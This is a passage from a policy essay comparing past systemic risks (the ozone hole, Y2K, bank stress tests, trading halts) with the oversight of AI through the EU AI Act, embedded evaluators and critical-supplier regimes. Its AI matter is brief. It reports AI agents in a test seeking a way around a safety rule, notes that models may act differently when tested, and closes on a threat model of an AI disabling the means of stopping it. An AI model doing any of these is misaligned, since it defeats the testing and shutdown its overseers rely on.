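Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, as CFC manufacturers pointed out, but scientists could test parts of the theory that CFCs destroy it. They measured the reactions in laboratories, and in 1976 they found chlorine monoxide, a compound the theory predicted, high in the atmosphere. The United States and a few other countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, based largely on the theory.

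In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the eventual ozone loss would be about 7 per cent. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Anyone following these figures in 1984 could reasonably have thought the danger was shrinking.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Satellites had recorded low values too, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine destroys ozone, but their theory did not predict the hole because it left out the reactions on icy clouds that the hole depended on.

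Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, on 16 September 1987, while research flights over Antarctica were still collecting the strongest evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole. The discovery of the hole had persuaded many governments to act before scientists could fully explain it.

The ozone case is good evidence that people can discover a serious danger by reasoning before anyone observes the harm. It helps less with predicting an AI takeover, because chlorine reacts the same way in a laboratory as in the sky, while an AI model may behave differently in a test than it would with real power.

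### The year-2000 computer fault

Listing only the warnings that were ignored and later proved right would make every warning seem justified. The year-2000 computer fault (Y2K) is a useful contrast because governments and companies took the warnings seriously and very little went wrong.

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected the programs to be replaced long before 2000, but many remained in use. A computer might then take "00" to mean 1900, and miscalculate a pension or shut down a machine. Thomas (2017) points out that software errors were familiar, but this one could make very many systems fail at the same time. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, and in this case the date was known in advance.

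US senators had begun to raise the Year 2000 computer problem by 1996. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999 by the Senate's special committee on the issue, called it "a worldwide collective crisis". The United States spent about $100 billion on preparations, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* puts the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion.

Most of the faults that occurred were small and brief. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists late Medicare payments, double charges on some credit cards, trouble with a spy satellite and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The total number of faults is unknown, because companies and governments had little reason to report those they could quietly fix.

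Many of the people who did the Y2K repairs think their work prevented a disaster. David Eddy, a programmer often credited with coining the term "Y2K", told Winter in *Separating Hype from Reality* that nothing bad happened because so many people had worked so hard. The Senate committee also judged the spending necessary.

However, places that had done little to prepare for Y2K also had few problems. Many schools and small businesses had waited to repair whatever broke. The economist John Quiggin considers how few problems these places had strong evidence that governments overreacted. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concludes that most of the spending was unproductive or misdirected.

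The comparison is not quite fair. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* says that software companies sent repairs around the world, which protected customers who had done nothing. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late could learn from others, and that many operators had extra staff ready or switched to manual control. Waiting for a breakdown is also safer when most others have already made repairs, because more programmers are free to help.

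Some of the forecasts were still far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery to fail. Later tests suggested 0.001 per cent. The most reasonable conclusion is that the fault was real and some repairs were essential, but much of the world could have spent less. It is hard to say how much less. Quiggin notes in a later article, *Y2K*, that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or which response was worth the cost.

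Systems can also fail together without the consequences people fear. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate, London, destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks couldn't reach their data for days because their main and backup sites were both inside the police cordon. There were no reports of any firm going out of business as a result, although many people at the time believed, with encouragement from companies selling backup services, that a business could hardly survive losing its computers.

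### Lessons from a small sample

The ozone hole shows that a danger known only from theory can turn out to be real, but not that most such dangers are. If experts gave 100 warnings of systemic disaster and ten came true, a history of only those ten, or only the other 90, would misrepresent how reliable the experts were. Nobody has a complete list of past warnings about systemic failure, and Y2K would be hard to classify on one, because a successful repair and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

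These cases suggest that people often understand how a system could fail long before they know how badly it will fail. Rajan underestimated the financial crisis, and forecasters overestimated the number of faulty chips. Official estimates of ozone loss were falling just before the hole appeared. AI researchers may be in a similar position, because they have measured how often different models make the same mistakes but can't yet say how much damage these shared mistakes will do to a bank or a hospital.

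The beta factor may be harder to use for AI than for generators. Engineers can estimate how often generators fail together because plants have tested similar machines for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a figure for last year's models may not apply to this year's. Some AI agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test also looked for a way around a safety rule, which a generator can't do.

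None of these histories is a precedent for a permanent loss of human control. People restored the power, rescued banks and stopped making most CFCs. A longer list of past disasters would have the same limitation, because we can only study disasters that humanity survived.

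## How systemic risks are managed, and what carries over to AI

The 2008 financial crisis, Three Mile Island and the 2003 blackout all led to new rules that have been in place long enough to judge how well they work. Regulators are now applying some of these rules to AI. This is difficult because each rule depends on conditions in its own industry, such as having a reliable estimate of how much one bank would lose if another failed.

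### Capital and stress tests

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it never has to repay, mostly money from shareholders. A bank with 100 in loans and 4 in capital fails if it loses 5, while one with 10 in capital survives the same loss and can keep lending. After 2008, regulators raised capital requirements and added a buffer that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones. This is an example of macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable and not only each firm sound.

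Banks had much more capital when Covid-19 arrived than they had in 2007, and they kept lending. Governments were also supporting borrowers, so this was only a partial test of the extra capital.

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest raising capital requirements to allow for more frequent cyberattacks, and letting supervisors demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently. Extra capital would help a bank pay for an AI failure, but it wouldn't restart a model that the bank's payments depend on. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that dependence on a few AI providers, or on similar models, may require "fundamental changes" to current rules.

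In a stress test, a supervisor imagines a severe recession, works out what each bank would lose, and makes the weak ones raise capital. The United States tested its 19 largest banks in 2009 and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Investors regained confidence, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise. But a test can miss weak banks if its scenario is poorly chosen. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, and four months later the country needed an international rescue.

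The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was using scenarios and simulations to study AI, and rejected the charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank already runs multi-round exercises in which firms learn what others have done and respond (Breeden, 2026). It is now running experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding.

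AI agents are in some ways easier to test than people, because a supervisor can run the same crisis with them a thousand times. But the supervisor needs the agents that firms use, along with their instructions, because a simulation with the wrong instructions could be badly misleading. Hansen and Lee's trading agents, for example, herded only after receiving guidance on maximising profit.

### Extra duties for the most important firms

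The Financial Stability Board lists about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. These banks must hold extra capital and plan how to close without a public rescue. The Board concluded in 2021 that such reforms had made banks more resilient but had left gaps. In 2023, when Credit Suisse was failing, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan for winding it down and arranged a takeover by UBS, with state support. These requirements may have made such failures rarer, but governments still don't trust the plans for handling them.

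The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to general-purpose models that it classes as having systemic risk. Their developers must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

The EU's code of practice turns these duties into procedures. A company that signs it decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and reports on each model before releasing it. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and up to 15 for some other harms. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but the Act's duties bind every developer that sells such a model in the EU. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

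These duties could catch a dangerous model before its release, which capital rules could not do. They cover dependence on a model less well. A developer can comply without knowing how many hospitals use its model, and the Act doesn't require a plan for how those hospitals would carry on if the developer went bankrupt.

### Trading halts

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by 7 per cent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a study of European markets in which such halts, known as circuit breakers, made prices less volatile once they took effect.

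They also cite research showing that prices become more volatile as they approach the limit. An extreme case occurred in China in January 2016, when new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the fourth trading day, investors rushed to sell before the market hit the limit, and it closed in less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rules that night.

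Breeden asked in her speech whether markets with AI agents need something similar, to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty models cause a meltdown. She presented this as an option to study and said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. By the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch, as Popowicz reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026).

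A market-wide halt should work as well with AI traders as with human ones, since it stops all orders regardless of who placed them. Halting only AI traders would be much harder. An exchange would have to know which orders came from AI, and firms could avoid the halt by having a person submit the orders or by trading in another country.

Outside finance, there is usually no falling price to show that something is wrong and no exchange that can stop everyone at once. Stopping may also do harm. Investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first can't make them all wait.

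### Backups and reliability standards

The Fukushima disaster shows both the value of using different kinds of backup and how easily they can fail. Most of the plant's generators needed seawater for cooling, but three used air. All three air-cooled generators survived the tsunami, yet two were useless because the water had ruined the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. The third kept working and helped save two reactors. A company that buys a second AI model should therefore check everything the two models share, including the cloud, the login system and the staff who know how to switch between them.

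Breeden suggests that important financial firms might need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their main systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. One bank could also take over another's basic functions, as banks in Ukraine have planned to do during wartime disruption. Bailey also asked for bare-metal recovery in his August letter to G20 ministers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

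Reliability rules for the US power grid were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout but became mandatory in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Grid operators must keep trees away from major lines and run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single major component. Trees now rarely cause major lines to fail. But in February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants and gas supplies in Texas, and more than four million homes and businesses lost electricity. Regulators had recommended winter preparations after a cold spell in 2011 but did not require them.

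British financial rules contain a similar standard that could apply to AI. A firm must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it could stay within those limits. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Jonathan Shelby argues that firms often check whether a model is accurate and fair without asking whether the service could continue if the model became unavailable. He recommends ranking each use of AI by how critical it is and how hard it would be to replace, then agreeing on a fallback and rehearsing it.

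This works for outages, but an AI model can also fail without stopping. Shelby gives the example of a lender that starts serving a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time, but the decisions get steadily worse. The model would never breach a four-hour limit on downtime, so the firm would also need a limit on errors. Even then, it might not discover the errors until borrowers started to default.

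### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew descended too early. Another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and warns others of the danger. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer since 1976, though better aircraft and training also helped. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how often a mistake occurs.

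AI needs similar arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, but most countries don't have them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable ones, based on public information up to the end of August. The EU's compulsory reports will help with serious incidents, but a near miss may not count as a serious incident.

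AI companies have one advantage over airlines in reporting near misses, because their agents often leave a complete record of what they did, whereas a pilot has to rely on memory. But a pilot who reports a near miss mainly risks losing a licence, while an engineer who does so may reveal an employer's secrets or an unfixed security flaw. A confidential reporting system for AI would need legal protection for staff and a recipient who could keep the reports secure.

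### Inspectors inside the company

American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. A poor rating embarrasses the chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the cost of insurance. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Government regulation became stricter over the same period, so the inspections can't account for the whole decline. They also missed serious damage at an Ohio plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in a reactor's lid.

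Nuclear operators had a strong reason to help one another, since another serious accident might have closed them all. Most also sold electricity in separate regions and had few secrets to protect from other operators. AI developers have some of the same incentive to cooperate, because a disaster at one would probably lead to restrictions on all. But they compete directly, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn techniques worth a great deal of money.

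Two developers have therefore brought in outside evaluators who don't build competing models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

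This is a real improvement on companies assessing their own work. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners have a legal right to be there and can start a process that forces the bank to change, while the METR staff depend on the company's invitation. A delay could also matter a great deal, because a warning that appears after a model's release comes too late to stop the release.

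Working at both companies could help METR notice a fault they share, if its agreements allow it to compare its findings. But anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. This is the problem of common-cause failure again, with people in place of generators. Having several assessors with different methods reduces it.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

The measures that deal most directly with dependence come from financial regulation. Both the EU and the UK now supervise some of the technology companies that many banks rely on, the EU under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK under its critical third parties regime.

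| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Rules took effect | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| First critical suppliers named | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number of critical suppliers | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies on the list | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

These figures are for 3 December 2026 in the EU (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026) and 17 November in the UK (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The UK list also includes the investment manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg and three providers of payment or other financial technology.

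OpenAI and Anthropic may join the EU's list. Officials said at a conference on 2 December that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but they set no timetable. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to add major AI and cloud providers to its own list before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. By mid-November the government had added cloud providers but not specialist AI developers.

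European regulators' criteria for designating critical technology suppliers to financial firms fit the systemic argument better than the AI Act's criteria do. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), regulators consider the effect of a large-scale failure, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, how concentrated that reliance is, and whether customers have a suitable alternative. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, as ESMA explains in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

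Regulators in the EU can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations and sometimes impose penalties. British regulators can also set rules for such suppliers directly (HM Treasury, 2024). The suppliers' duties under these rules include testing how their services would cope with a severe disruption and reporting incidents to regulators and affected customers, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

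Suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures covered by the EU's first annual report under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). It is too soon to know whether supervising suppliers makes failures rarer.

The oversight is also limited. In Britain it covers only the resilience of particular services to financial firms, so a hospital that uses the same cloud gets no formal protection. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU regulators may have little control over American cloud providers, even when a European subsidiary is on the list. Cecchetti and colleagues add that DORA aims to keep a supplier's service running and doesn't consider the systemic risks the supplier may create. Regulators might not be concerned about a model that gave thousands of banks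 the same bad advice, as long as the service kept running.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

Bank regulators can limit exposures because they can measure them. A bank normally may not have more than 25 per cent of its core capital at risk with one borrower. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent figure for AI. Suppose one bank uses a model for 40 per cent of its loan decisions and could replace it in two hours, while another uses the model for only 5 per cent of its payments but would need a week to replace it. The second bank may be in greater danger even though it uses the model less.

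The nearest thing to exposure data is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), the survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of British financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, roughly those whose failure would matter most. The figure doesn't show how many of those systems rely on the same model. A register of contracts may not show this either, because a bank may buy one company's software that runs on another company's model. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, which should help.

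Finance also has a lender of last resort. If a sound bank runs out of cash, a central bank can create money and lend it within hours. No public body can create chips or data centres that quickly. A government could reserve computing capacity in advance and give it to hospitals and banks during an outage, but the reserve would be expensive and might run out. Extra capacity also wouldn't help if the fault were in the model, just as a central bank's loan can't save a bank whose assets are worthless.

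AI products change too quickly for some kinds of supervision. Breeden notes that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. If a supervisor visits once a year, that length grows about threefold between visits at the earlier rate and eightfold at the later one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that checking firms' conduct after the event is no longer an effective way to manage such risks. It recommends giving developers more responsibility, because the firms that use AI agents often can't predict or control them. Microsoft helped fund the research, though the paper's proposal could also put more duties on Microsoft.

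A rule that specifies an outcome should last longer than one that specifies a technology. For example, a requirement to be able to make payments for two days without a particular supplier makes as much sense for next year's AI model as for this year's.

The last difference is rivalry between states. The Paris Call of November 2026 shows how hard it is to agree on common rules. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

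Rivals have cooperated on safety before. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a worldwide association in Moscow, which still organises visits between plants. But neither side expected better power stations to win the Cold War, whereas governments that see AI as a source of military power may be much less willing to let foreigners inspect it. Sharing alerts about incidents is a more realistic place to start, since an alert reveals less than an inspection. EU and British financial regulators took a modest step in this direction in January 2026, when they agreed to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

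### Whether the rules help large firms or only look like safety

One objection is that large companies can afford rules that small ones can't. A compliance cost of €5 million a year is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €50 million, but 0.05 per cent for one that earns €10 billion. Rules meant to reduce concentration could therefore increase it. Banks may also prefer a supplier that regulators already supervise, so being supervised could help a company win customers. Marc Andries, a director of DORA oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the regime, according to Business Quarter. They may want better safety or the status that supervision brings.

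Regulators have partly answered this objection by applying the heaviest duties only to the most important suppliers. Small developers are exempt, and the British government expects its list of these suppliers to stay short. The FCA also stresses, in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, that being on the list is not the same as being authorised. Regulators could also make it easier for customers to switch, for example by requiring suppliers to let them take their data and settings elsewhere. That would improve resilience and help smaller competitors.

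Other critics say such rules create an appearance of safety. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports that some scholars call the AI Act's systemic-risk duties "risk theatre", because a company can complete every assessment even though nobody has settled which risks count as systemic. False reassurance could be worse than no rule, since people who believe somebody has checked a model may take less care themselves.

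The Irish banks that passed their stress test show that this worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for improving the tests than for abandoning them. A test is useful if a company can fail it and faces consequences for failing. Turning off a bank's AI supplier for a day to see whether customers can still pay their bills would meet that standard, unlike a form in which the bank describes its commitment to resilience. British and EU rules also leave financial firms responsible for their own suppliers, so a bank can't excuse a failure by pointing out that regulators supervised the supplier.

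### What resilience is worth if the worst fears are wrong

Many resilience measures are worth taking even if AI never threatens humanity. Suppose a hospital spends £100,000 a year practising how to work without its AI system. If an outage costs £500,000 when staff are unprepared and £100,000 when they are ready, the practice pays for itself if the hospital expects at least one outage every four years. The hospital can make that decision without estimating the probability of human extinction. Cloud services and software updates already fail, and the same preparations help with floods and ordinary cyberattacks.

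This makes resilience a natural compromise between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't. But a second supplier, spare computers and staff who practise old skills cost money and look wasteful in years without a crisis, and governments tend to relax expensive protections as memories of the last crisis fade. In December 2026, for example, the Federal Reserve scheduled a meeting on a proposal to lower banks' capital requirements, according to ABA Banking Journal.

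People who worry most about an AI takeover can reply that resilience may do little against a single decisive failure. Backups work well against accidents because nothing is deliberately trying to disable them, but an attacker who can break into both the main system and its backup can attack them on the same day. A superintelligent AI seeking control might wait to act until it had disabled the means of stopping it, and extra bank capital would not help in that case.

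Some preparations could still make a takeover harder. If engineers can run a power grid by hand, whoever controls its AI system has less power over everyone else. The same skills would help against a human plotter. These measures reduce what an attacker gains from controlling AI, but they can't make a dangerous model safe. Safety depends on work done before release, such as testing the model, protecting it from theft and limiting what it can do without permission. For this, the AI Act and the embedded assessors are more useful than capital buffers or spare suppliers, provided that somebody can stop a release if the model fails its tests.
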